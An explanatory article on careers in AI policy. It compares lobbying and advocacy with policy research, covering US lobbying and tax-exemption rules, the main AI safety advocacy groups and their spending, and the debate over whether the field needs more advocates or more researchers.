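# Working in AI policy as an advocate or lobbyist, compared with working as a researcher

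## What counts as lobbying, and where does research end?

People outside government who want to shape the rules governments are writing for artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do one of two jobs. A policy researcher works out what a government should do. She might estimate how much computing power a licensing rule should cover, or study how an inspector could test a model for dangerous abilities, and she publishes what she finds. An advocate tries to bring about a particular decision by meeting officials, building coalitions, drafting amendments or getting voters to write to their representatives. Lobbying is the part of advocacy that aims at specific legislation or official decisions. In the United States, a registered lobbyist is someone paid to do enough lobbying that her employer must list her in a public federal database.

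Many people who face this choice come to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The movement is a large source of money and staff for AI safety work. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in the movement, lists AI governance and policy among its most strongly recommended paths.

The jobs overlap. An analyst who publishes a report on Monday may explain it to a Senate aide on Thursday, and that conversation may or may not count as lobbying. Two bodies of federal law define lobbying differently, and an organisation has to comply with both. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) governs who must register and report, while the tax code governs how much lobbying a non-profit may do and who may pay for it.

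### Who has to register

The LDA puts no ceiling on lobbying. Past certain thresholds, organisations have to disclose it, whether they are charities, companies or unions.

The Act's definition of lobbying is based on the "lobbying contact". The statutory text, reproduced on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, defines this as an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, a federal rule or executive order, any other government policy or programme, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. (An organisation that lobbies for itself is its own client.) Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and everyone in the Executive Office, the top ranks of the agencies, generals and admirals, and lower-level political appointees. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered,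 so a researcher who briefs a career engineer at a standards agency has not made a lobbying contact, even if she argued strongly for a policy.

"Lobbying activities" is the wider term. It takes in the contacts themselves, the planning and research behind them, and coordination with other people's lobbying.

An employee becomes a lobbyist when she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends 20 percent or more of her time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued jointly by the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives and the Secretary of the Senate, phone calls to two officials on the same day count as two contacts, and the second contact may come in a later quarter than the first. Some widely used summaries get the time test slightly wrong. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds*,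 a fact sheet for non-profits, and the law firm Venable's *Lobbying*, in Political Law Briefing, both give the threshold as "more than 20%". The statute exempts only people below 20 percent, so an employee who spends exactly one day of a five-day week on lobbying meets the time test.

An employer with a lobbyist on staff must register only if it also spends more than $16,000 on lobbying activities in a calendar quarter, or expects to. For a lobbying firm, which works for outside clients, the threshold is more than $3,500 in income from the client in question. The statute, as published on govinfo, adjusts both amounts for inflation every fourth year after 1997, so the next adjustment is due in January 2029.

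Once the tests are met, the employer has 45 days to register, counting from the lobbyist's second contact or from the day it hired her to lobby, whichever came first. It must then file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The reports list the bills and issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, the lobbyists' names and the money involved, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Twice a year, the employer and each lobbyist separately report their political contributions.

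Under the statute, research counts as a lobbying activity if it is "intended, at the time it is performed, for use in contacts". The test is purpose, so even a careful, footnoted memo can meet it. But the statute's definition of a lobbying contact excludes several things that policy researchers do all the time: publishing articles and reports, testifying to a congressional committee, filing public comments on a proposed rule, and answering in writing when an official asks for specific information.

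Alliance for Justice tells non-profits that testimony and other exempt communications do not count towards the 20 percent. But under the Clerk's stricter guidance, an exempt communication still counts as a lobbying activity if it supports another communication that is a lobbying contact. A cautious employer would follow this guidance, even though it lacks the force of law and does not bind the US Attorney's Office in Washington, which enforces the Act.

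Take two analysts at one think tank, each working a 520-hour quarter, so that 20 percent comes to 104 hours. The first spends most of her time on a public report about testing AI models. She also comments on a proposed Commerce Department rule, testifies before a House committee, and meets Senate aides three times to argue for a bill. The meetings and the preparation for them take 60 hours. She has made more than one contact, but at 11.5 percent of her time she is not a lobbyist. (Had she written the report mainly as ammunition for those meetings, its hours would count too, and she would be well over.)

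The second analyst holds the same three meetings but spends 120 hours on them, mostly writing a line-by-line memo for the aides and agreeing tactics with other groups' lobbyists. That is 23 percent of her working time, which makes her a lobbyist. Whether the think tank must register now depends on how much it spends on lobbying. If her time costs $100 an hour with overheads, the total is $12,000, which is below the threshold. If a junior colleague also spent 50 hours researching the memo at the same rate, the total rises to $17,000 and the think tank must register. The colleague isn't named on the form, because someone who makes no lobbying contacts is not a lobbyist, even if she spends all her working hours supporting other people's contacts.

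### What the register leaves out

The LDA does not cover lobbying of state governments or grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a specific bill. In one of the Clerk's examples, a company that wants a bypass built pays for advertisements asking citizens to contact their representatives. The company reports what it spent planning the campaign as federal lobbying, but not what it spent on the advertising. An AI group could therefore run a large public campaign, or work full time on bills in state capitals, and show little or nothing in the federal database.

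The database also omits organisations that should have registered but did not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, checks a sample of reports every year, and its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) found that most lobbyists could document what they had filed. But the GAO's legal mandate does not extend to finding those who never filed, so a group's absence from the database is weak evidence that it does not lobby.

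The U.S. Congress' *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (2026), a bill now in the House (H.R. 7231), would lower the 20 percent test to 10 percent. That would cover the first analyst above, at 11.5 percent, though her employer would still have to pass the $16,000 mark before registering. The bill would also cover paid strategists who don't make lobbying contacts themselves. An adviser who has authority to direct or substantially influence someone else's lobbying contact, and who knows that it took place, would be treated as having made it. Delia Ramirez, the Illinois Democrat who sponsors the bill, argues in a release from her office that wealthy donors now reach politicians through unregistered lobbyists. She introduced the bill on 22 January 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. In June the tracker Modern Action still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse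 unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Charities and social welfare organisations

Tax law affects what an organisation can do more than the LDA does, because tax law sets real limits. Most US think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, while many advocacy groups are "social welfare" organisations under section 501(c)(4).

A charity may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains that a 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity.

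Groups with that freedom have a harder time raising money. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but they generally cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) as charitable donations. Some of these gifts may qualify as business expenses, according to the Internal Revenue Service's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*.

Private foundations, which rich families typically set up to make grants, may give a charity general support so long as they do not earmark the money for lobbying. The grant stays within the rules even if the charity later spends it on lobbying, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. For a single project, a foundation may give up to the amount budgeted for work other than lobbying, so it can give $400,000 to a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying. Grants to a 501(c)(4) are much more restricted. Alliance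 for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024) explains that the money may pay only for charitable work, not lobbying or voter registration. The foundation must look into the group's record beforehand, sign a written agreement and collect reports on the spending.

Under section 1611 of title 2 of the US Code, set out on the U.S. Senate's *Exempt Organizations* page, a 501(c)(4) that engages in lobbying activities cannot receive a federal award, grant or loan. It can still sell services to an agency, because Congress removed contracts from the ban in 1996, according to the amendment notes on Justia.

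### How much a charity may spend

By default, lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, but nobody has defined "substantial". According to Venable's lawyers in Political Law Briefing, the IRS has sometimes looked at the share of spending and sometimes at the share of activities, and has never set a number. A charity can replace this test with a spending limit by filing a one-page form, the 501(h) election.

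The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale. A charity may spend on lobbying:

- 20 percent of its first $500,000 of spending on its charitable purposes
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
- 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million, up to a total allowance of $1 million

A charity that spends $4 million a year may spend $350,000 of it on lobbying. The first three bands contribute $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000, and the remaining $2.5 million contributes $125,000. No more than a quarter of the allowance, $87,500, may go on grassroots lobbying. The allowance reaches its $1 million cap at $17 million of spending, so the permitted share shrinks as a charity grows, from 8.75 percent at $4 million to 2 percent at $50 million.

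A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit in one year pays a 25 percent tax on the excess. If the $4 million charity spent $400,000 on lobbying, it would owe $12,500. A charity that persistently exceeds the limit over four years can lose its tax exemption.

What counts against the allowance is not what counts under the LDA. The Treasury's regulation, in the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, concerns legislation only, but at every level of government. Direct lobbying means putting a view on specific legislation to a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps to write it. Grassroots lobbying means putting such a view to the public and encouraging people to act on it. The same piece of work can fall on different sides of the two laws:

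| Activity | Lobbying contact under the LDA? | Lobbying for a charity under 501(h)? |
|---|---|---|
| Urging a senator's aide to back a federal AI bill | Yes | Yes, direct |
| Urging the Commerce Secretary to tighten an export rule | Yes | No |
| Urging a state legislator to back a state AI bill | No | Yes, direct |
| Emailing the public to ask them to call their senators about a bill | No | Yes, grassroots |
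| Testifying against a bill in Congress on one's own initiative | No | Yes, direct |
| Publishing a full and fair study that endorses a bill | No | No |

An organisation that works only on agency rules might have registered lobbyists and yet use none of its 501(h) allowance. A charity that has made the 501(h) election may also report its tax-law lobbying total under the LDA instead of the LDA figure. That total includes state and grassroots work, so two groups that do the same amount of federal lobbying can report quite different sums in their LDA filings.

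### Research that takes a side

The last row of the table depends on an exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Despite the name, a charity may use such research to argue for a position, and even for a named bill, as long as it presents the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The charity must not distribute the research only to people on one side, and the research must not directly tell readers to contact legislators.

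The Treasury's examples show where the exception stops. A study of a pesticide qualifies if it gives the pesticide's advantages as well as its harms, even if it concludes that the Senate should pass a pending ban and names the undecided senators on the committee. It no longer qualifies if it adds the sentence "You should write to the undecided committee members". A "fact sheet" that cites only the experiments supporting its own side also fails, even with no call to action. The rule is generous to think tanks, because good research has to treat contrary evidence honestly anyway, and doing so helps keep the cost of that research out of the lobbying budget.

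If a charity publishes a study that takes a view on a bill and later sends it out with a request to contact legislators, the cost of producing the study may retroactively count as grassroots lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *When Must Non-Lobbying Materials Be Retroactively Counted as Grassroots Lobbying?* explains that this "subsequent use" rule covers only money paid in the six months before the charity first uses the study with such a request. Suppose a charity pays $1,000 for a report in January and $500 in February, shows it to 50 people, and on 1 August emails it to 10,000 with a request to write to their senators. Only the $500 from February counts, plus the cost of the email campaign. If the charity had first circulated the report widely as plain research, none of the production cost would count. The rule never applies to direct lobbying, so giving a published study to a senator does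 not turn the study into a lobbying expense.

Even with these exceptions, a charity that campaigns hard for a bill soon reaches its lobbying limit, and it can never campaign for a candidate. Many groups therefore run a charity alongside a 501(c)(4) organisation, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. The charity collects tax-deductible gifts and foundation grants, publishes research and lobbies within its limit. The 501(c)(4) can lobby as much as it can afford and may also campaign in elections. If the charity gives the 501(c)(4) a grant for lobbying, that money counts towards the charity's own limit.

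### The United Kingdom

Britain's statutory register of lobbyists is much narrower than the American one. The Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014 created a register of consultant lobbyists, meaning people and firms who communicate with ministers or permanent secretaries (the civil servants who run departments) on behalf of paying clients. In-house staff do not have to register, so a think tank's head of policy could spend her whole week pressing ministers for an AI bill without appearing on it. A consultant who spoke only to backbench MPs would not have to register either. Outsiders who want to know which AI groups have met a minister have to check the lists of ministerial meetings that departments publish.

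## Which groups lobby for AI safety, and whom do they hire?

Most AI safety advocacy groups are a few years old, and even the larger ones are small by Washington standards. The five described here all want governments to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but they differ in how much they ask for and how bluntly they talk to legislators about catastrophe.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the broadest agenda. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, co-founded it in 2023 as a 501(c)(4). According to the 80,000 Hours career guide *AI safety advocacy*, ARI wants a federal framework that covers consumer protection (especially for minors), export controls and the dangers of the most advanced models. It also fights attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. ARI has its own policy research team, so its lobbyists can answer aides' questions about both chip exports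 and children's use of chatbots.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) hires people who already know Congress. It reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024 and named two lobbyists (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. Satya Thallam had been chief economist of a Senate committee and a senior counsellor in the White House budget office. ARI spent $2.81 million on lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026, according to the political data service Legis1. It paid three outside firms a total of $980,000 and retained a fourth, Neil Hill Global Strategies, in January 2026.

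In 2025 ARI helped to organise a letter against a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. The Longterm Wiki entry *Americans for Responsible Innovation* counts 260 state legislators among the signatories (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent). Congress dropped the ban. The letter probably helped, but child safety campaigners, artists and state officials also fought the ban, and nobody can say how much any one group contributed.

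Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was still at school, and it remains a youth-led organisation that works in state capitals as well as in Washington. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, an unofficial summary of lobbying records, describes it as a 501(c)(4). In its report for the second quarter of 2025, Encode AI (2025) declared $50,000 of federal lobbying on three main subjects. It lobbied the Senate on the proposed ban on state AI laws, sought provisions in the annual defence bill on AI reliability research and weapons of mass destruction, and lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, posted without the subject's consent. 80,000 Hours credits Encode with helping to pass that Act and California's SB 53. A second Congress.wiki entry lists $90,000 of federal lobbying across three filings, which excludes Encode's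 work on state bills.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the 501(c)(4) arm of the research charity run by Dan Hendrycks, has a narrower focus. It frames AI safety as a matter of national security and now works mainly on chip security, which means keeping advanced AI chips from smugglers and foreign rivals. It has backed proposals to verify where exported chips end up and to add staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Earlier, it worked at the state level and co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode. The California legislature passed that safety bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

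Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the group's 2025 lobbying spending at about $420,000, with $310,000 spent in-house and $110,000 paid to the law firm Michael Best. The site checked this figure but could not verify it. The total may also be too high, because an organisation's own lobbying report is supposed to include payments to outside firms, so adding the two could count the $110,000 twice.

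ControlAI, a group run by Andrea Miotti that started in London, asks for the most. It wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Its staff brief legislators individually on the risk of human extinction and then ask for their public support. They began with British parliamentarians and have since done the same with members of the US Congress. By its own count, ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians in the United Kingdom by May 2025, and more than 100 had backed its campaign by that December. Britain's narrow lobbying register has no spending figure to compare with the American ones.

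Those counts are good evidence of access, and of the willingness of a fair number of politicians to put their names to a warning about extinction, which many people in Washington had assumed no politician would do. They don't show how anyone would vote. The statement signed by British supporters calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a ban on superintelligence. Some signatories may have held that view before ControlAI approached them. Ministers control most of the House of Commons timetable, so a hundred signatures from backbenchers, peers and members of the devolved legislatures cannot produce a law unless the government wants one.

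### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) has closed, but it is the best documented of the five groups because its people wrote at length about its work and why it ran out of money. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. Several left soon after the first professional hires arrived that winter, and the staff reached its full size of ten only in January 2025. CAIP hired Jason Green-Lowe to write legislation, but he also ended up running the organisation, recruiting its staff and drafting its grant applications.

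He described CAIP's record in a public appeal for funds in May 2025. The group was a 501(c)(4) that concentrated on Congress. It reasoned that a new president can cancel an executive order and Congress can override a state law, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws. Its main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which would make developers of the most advanced systems pay for private audits and let a small government office block a model's release if the audit looked inadequate. The largest data centres would have to check who their customers were. The government would gain emergency powers over an AI system that was causing a catastrophe, and groups of people who suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue.

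CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development. In Green-Lowe's experience, congressional aides who heard that idea gave blank stares and ended the meeting quickly, whereas talk of security audits got CAIP invited back. (ControlAI has had a warmer hearing for a bolder message, though mostly in another country.)

The daily work of CAIP's lobbyists was meeting congressional aides. They tried to see most of the aides who handled AI about once a quarter, for half an hour each. To meet new ones, the group held happy hours and panels on subjects that aides already cared about, such as AI and music. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. Over its life CAIP held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers.

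Green-Lowe concedes that most offices will give even an unwelcome group a meeting or two with a junior aide, because refusing would cause more trouble. He puts less weight on the number of meetings than on the legislative directors and committee lawyers who came back to ask for CAIP's advice. He also says three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. Edits of this kind would, for example, give a safety office more power or protect its officials' financial independence. Washington etiquette prevented him from naming the offices, so outsiders can't check the claim, and none of the three bills passed.

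Another of his examples is easier to verify. He writes that CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on developing customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. The bill was fairly uncontroversial, very easy to endorse, and dealt with a risk that AI safety groups talk about constantly, which is that terrorists could use AI to design a bioweapon.

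In 2024 CAIP found it easier to raise money than to hire. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that a new employee took about 80 hours to recruit and one hour to fund. He built his team for those conditions. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 in the bank. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others had turned it down without sharing any specific criticism. CAIP closed later that year.

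A former member of his staff has given a less flattering account. He admits that CAIP hired too quickly, which left people in jobs that did not suit them and the team short of technical expertise. It lacked a clear direction, colleagues developed competing ideas of its mission, and two founding members left early. He still complains that funders set the bar for advocacy unreasonably high and prefer projects with quick, concrete outputs, which suits research better. But after talking to people who knew the funding world, he blamed the funders less and decided that CAIP's own mistakes had played a larger part than he had thought. That change of mind makes him more credible than the director, who had 30 days of money left. The funders have not published their reasons, so how far CAIP caused its own failure remains open.

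### What the companies spend

Even a fully funded CAIP would have had far less money than the companies it wanted to regulate. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026), more than CAIP needed for a year of salaries, rent and events. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the same quarter. In the third quarter, those two and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the watchdog group POGO's analysis of lobbying filings. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta's spending for that quarter at $5.9 million, more than twice what ARI, the biggest spender of the safety groups here, had spent in nearly two years.

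Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI issues at least once that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and found that the vast majority represented corporate interests. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

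Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, another advocacy group, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO points out that some companies favour more oversight, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among the subjects on which Anthropic lobbied, as safety groups do. Disclosure forms record the topic of lobbying but need not state which side a company took, so the totals indicate industry's capacity to make itself heard but not how much of the money went into fighting safety rules.

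### The jobs

80,000 Hours describes four typical jobs in an advocacy group. A government affairs lead gets to know legislators' aides and agency officials and asks them to support or oppose measures. A general counsel drafts and reviews bill text and makes sure the organisation follows the law. A communications adviser turns research into press releases, social media posts and quotes for journalists. An organising director recruits volunteers and runs protests or call-in campaigns.

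Leaving one of these posts empty hurts a group of ten. CAIP tried to do without some of them, and congressional offices began asking which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its bill. Green-Lowe writes that CAIP lost credibility when it had no good answer.

Employers want lobbyists who have worked in government. 80,000 Hours ranks a staff job in the executive branch, Congress or a state politician's office as the most valuable preparation, followed by work in public relations or communications. CAIP's government relations team included a former legislative director to a Republican congressman and a former technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman. Encode is the exception, since neither of the two lobbyists in its 2025 report listed an earlier government post.

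Experience at an AI company or a think tank helps, but some advocates told 80,000 Hours that candidates overestimate how much AI expertise the job requires. According to Green-Lowe, the people with a long record of caring about AI safety are mostly philosophers and computer scientists, who seldom know how to get things done on Capitol Hill, while people who do know Capitol Hill have rarely thought about the dangers of AI. CAIP hired some of each and had them teach one another, which worked but took time.

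Beginners have few ways into AI safety advocacy. Many advocates already have ten or more years of professional experience, and unlike research, advocacy has no established fellowship to train people for the work. 80,000 Hours suggests that newcomers spend a year as a legislative staffer, in corporate lobbying or public relations, or on a campaign for another cause, such as consumer protection or animal welfare. They can also volunteer for a grassroots group while keeping their current job. Other employers include the AI Policy Network, which lobbies in Washington, and the Secure AI Project, which concentrates on state bills. But the field is small, and 80,000 Hours warns that people without relevant experience may struggle to find a full-time job.

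According to its accounts, CAIP spent more than 90 percent of its $1.6 million budget on salaries and health insurance for ten people, an average of roughly $150,000 each. That average includes everyone from the executive director to a part-time junior research fellow, so it is a poor guide to starting salaries. Green-Lowe called the pay well below the market rate for such experienced people in Washington. When CAIP offered less in 2024, the candidates it attracted tended to have "serious and obvious problems".

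### Research posts, and moving between the two

A policy researcher produces reports, forecasts, legal analyses and proposals detailed enough for an official to use. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* calls earlier research experience the single most important qualification for this work. Some posts also require a master's degree or a doctorate. Fellowships are a common way into policy work, and several, such as Horizon and TechCongress, include training and a mentor. Many fellowships are aimed at people with advanced degrees, but some accept new graduates.

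An advocate may also write a good deal, but only to get a decision changed. "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages," one expert told 80,000 Hours. The expert thinks almost nobody in government will read the 50 pages except the few staff who are already working out how to implement a policy. Those few readers can matter a lot. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, began studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI at all. Its researchers later testified to Congress on the subject, and its founding director advised the president on technology and national security.

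Researchers and advocates both find it hard to know whether they have made a difference. Experts have warned 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research may prove useless, and that even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually unclear whether a given paper contributed. Bills fail for reasons outside advocates' control, and when one passes, several groups claim credit. A researcher's next employer can at least read her report and judge its quality, whether or not any official acted on it, but an advocate's best work may have to stay secret, as the details of CAIP's three edits did.

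People do move between the two. *The US AI policy landscape*, another guide from 80,000 Hours, calls the line between think tanks and advocacy organisations blurry. Many junior congressional staffers come from think tanks, and new administrations recruit from think tanks that share their politics. A junior researcher sometimes follows a senior colleague into government. Moving from government into advocacy is typically easier than the reverse, so someone who wants to do both is usually better off starting in government.

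Congress is the easiest part of government to enter without an advanced degree. A strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, and three years there often count for more in Washington than three years at a think tank. The drawbacks are that starting pay is low, staffers work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, and they almost always become identified with one party and rarely switch.

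## Does AI policy need more advocates or more researchers?

In 2023, 80,000 Hours listed advocacy and lobbying as one of six kinds of work in AI governance, alongside government jobs, policy research, industry posts, auditing and international coordination. It knew of few openings for advocates because there was not yet a large public movement to regulate AI. It was much more positive in its 2026 review of AI safety advocacy, calling the work impactful and often neglected. It thinks the next few years could be especially important because many legislators are still forming their views.

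Even so, it rates advocacy as "sometimes recommended", which means the job will be the best option for some people if it suits them unusually well. The charity recommends AI governance and policy as a whole more strongly than advocacy, so the lower rating probably has more to do with fit than with doubts about the work.

80,000 Hours argues for policy research because governments will need policies against risks that nobody can yet describe well, and it thinks researchers have to start on those policies now. The research is slow to produce results, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the policy was a good one.

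80,000 Hours argues that advocacy is neglected by citing a survey in which AI safety leaders identified it as the most under-resourced subfield relative to its importance, but the survey was smaller and less precise than this suggests. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, polled the people who were coming. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. When asked which subfields it was most important to give significantly more resources, 58 people chose up to three from a list of 14. The leading group was advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (putting pressure on AI companies) and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent.

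Policy and governance, the category on that list that best fits policy research, finished in the same leading group as advocacy. The poll is therefore good evidence that these 58 people wanted more work on institutions, but it is little help in choosing between advocacy and research. One critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30 percent of the thinking on AI safety and catastrophic risk, and an organiser accepted in reply that the event drew on a particular cluster of views.

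### The case for moving people into advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's former director, has made the most detailed argument for more advocates, in a series of posts called *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). Using websites and LinkedIn pages, he sorted the staff of US organisations that favour some form of AI regulation by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations, communications and engagement staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation mostly did. He found the full-time equivalent of 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

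He left out government employees, technical safety researchers, most professors and students, and people who recruit or raise money for the field. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress, and CAIP's own ten, whom he expected to be looking for other work soon. Counting CAIP's staff as advocates would lower the ratio only to 3.1, and counting Epoch's as researchers would raise it only to 4.0.

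A bigger weakness is that Green-Lowe made what he calls snap judgements about who works on AI governance, and he has not published the list. Job titles are also an imperfect guide to how people spend their time. For example, an analyst who spends every Thursday with Senate aides counts as a researcher. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional advocate. That still leaves roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

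A lopsided ratio of researchers to advocates could be sensible, so he also argues that the main obstacle to safer AI is the incentives of the companies developing it, which he thinks researchers already understand well enough. A company that releases a dangerous model early keeps most of the profit while other people bear most of the harm. A law or a successful lawsuit might change these incentives, but another paper won't.

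He then ranks jobs by their distance from the change he wants. Legislators and regulators can change a company's incentives directly. Advocates are one step away, people who draft model bills are two, and people who comment on others' proposals are three. Most academic research on AI governance, in his view, is four steps away or more. Work several steps away can be valuable, but only if plenty of people are there to use it. A builder with a thousand carpenters should hire a surveyor, but a builder with one carpenter and five surveyors should teach one of the surveyors carpentry, even if it takes six months.

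Green-Lowe's meetings in Congress support his case for more advocates better than his carpenter analogy does. In December 2024, at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Correcting their misunderstanding required no research. He also lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to politicians.

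In 2026 the head of a French AI safety think tank made much the same case. He argued that political will is now the bottleneck and cited a figure of about 3.6 researchers per advocate. That figure comes from Green-Lowe's 2025 count, so the two posts rely on a single estimate. He would like one advocate per researcher, or perhaps three. He points out that companies already have officials' attention. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI with senior people at the European Commission in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

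Both men have a stake in the answer. Green-Lowe was trying to save his organisation when he began the series, and the Frenchman discloses that he runs a think tank that does the work he wants funders to support.

### How much money goes to advocacy?

A former member of Green-Lowe's staff estimates that less than 3 percent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, by which he mostly means 501(c)(4) groups that lobby. He got a figure below 2 percent from public lists of grants, but many grants never appear on those lists, and he is 90 percent confident that the true share is between 1 and 15 percent. Someone who knows the funding world suggested 2.5 percent as a best guess.

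Nobody knows total AI safety spending either, which he estimates at $400 million to $2 billion a year. Based on the extremes of both ranges, direct advocacy could receive between $4 million and $300 million a year. His central guess for advocacy is $20 million.

The total includes technical safety research, so the 3 percent isn't comparable to the ratio of governance researchers to advocates. Tax law also discourages foundations from funding 501(c)(4) groups, whatever the foundations think of them. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has complained more generally of growing misconceptions about what the funder does and doesn't support in AI, and why. Given the estimate, lobbying probably gets a small share of the money, but that doesn't mean the share is too small.

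### The case for keeping people in research

Moving researchers into advocacy makes most sense if they have already worked out what advocates should ask for. Some readers of the French post doubted that they had. One worried that future models may keep learning after release, which could make many of today's safety tests useless, and that advocates might by then have used their influence to push for the wrong rules. The author replied that he doesn't think known measures are enough for superintelligence, but he wants companies to adopt the cheap ones anyway, partly because incident reports and outside testing would show when the measures start to fail.

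That is a good answer for reporting rules, which are useful even if the theory behind them is wrong. It is weaker for ambitious measures, where the details matter more. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, had estimated that a strong international agreement would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from about 45 percent to 7 percent. He now puts the second figure at about 19 percent and says a good deal depends on how well governments carry out the plan. These are one man's guesses, but the revision removes about a third of the benefit that the French post had claimed for political will. The post argues that governments will implement an agreement well if they care enough about it, but they would still need to know what their inspectors should look for.

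Muehlhauser was cautious for a similar reason. In 2021 he wrote that there was no consensus on how best to respond to AI, or even on whether speeding up its development would be good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe considers "tentatively" out of date because he thinks any of several basic rules would be better than none.

But a bad law could be worse than none, and it might last, since Congress repeals fewer than one law outright in an average two-year term. CAIP chose to work on Congress partly because federal laws endure, but that durability is also a risk. Green-Lowe would let an expert office rewrite a law's technical thresholds as AI changes, and his former colleague suggests expiry dates. Green-Lowe also calculates that if a law has a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million, the law is worth $1 trillion,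 against about $1 billion a year in compliance costs for the industry. But a 0.1 percent chance that the law causes such a catastrophe would cancel the whole benefit. The calculation is therefore a strong reason to get the law right, which partly requires research.

An incompetent advocate can also do more damage than an incompetent researcher, whose paper goes unread. Congressional staff have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that a single badly run meeting may make other groups lose access or credibility. Green-Lowe's former colleague doubts that groups on the same side compete much for attention, noting that Representative Bill Foster went to other AI safety events after attending one of CAIP's. But Foster is only one congressman and may have been interested already, so his example doesn't show that such competition is rare. Donors also have trouble telling whether a group is doing damage.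 One commenter on CAIP's closure said he couldn't tell from outside whether an advocacy group was offending people or crowding out better ones, so he gave weight to the number of funders who had turned it down.

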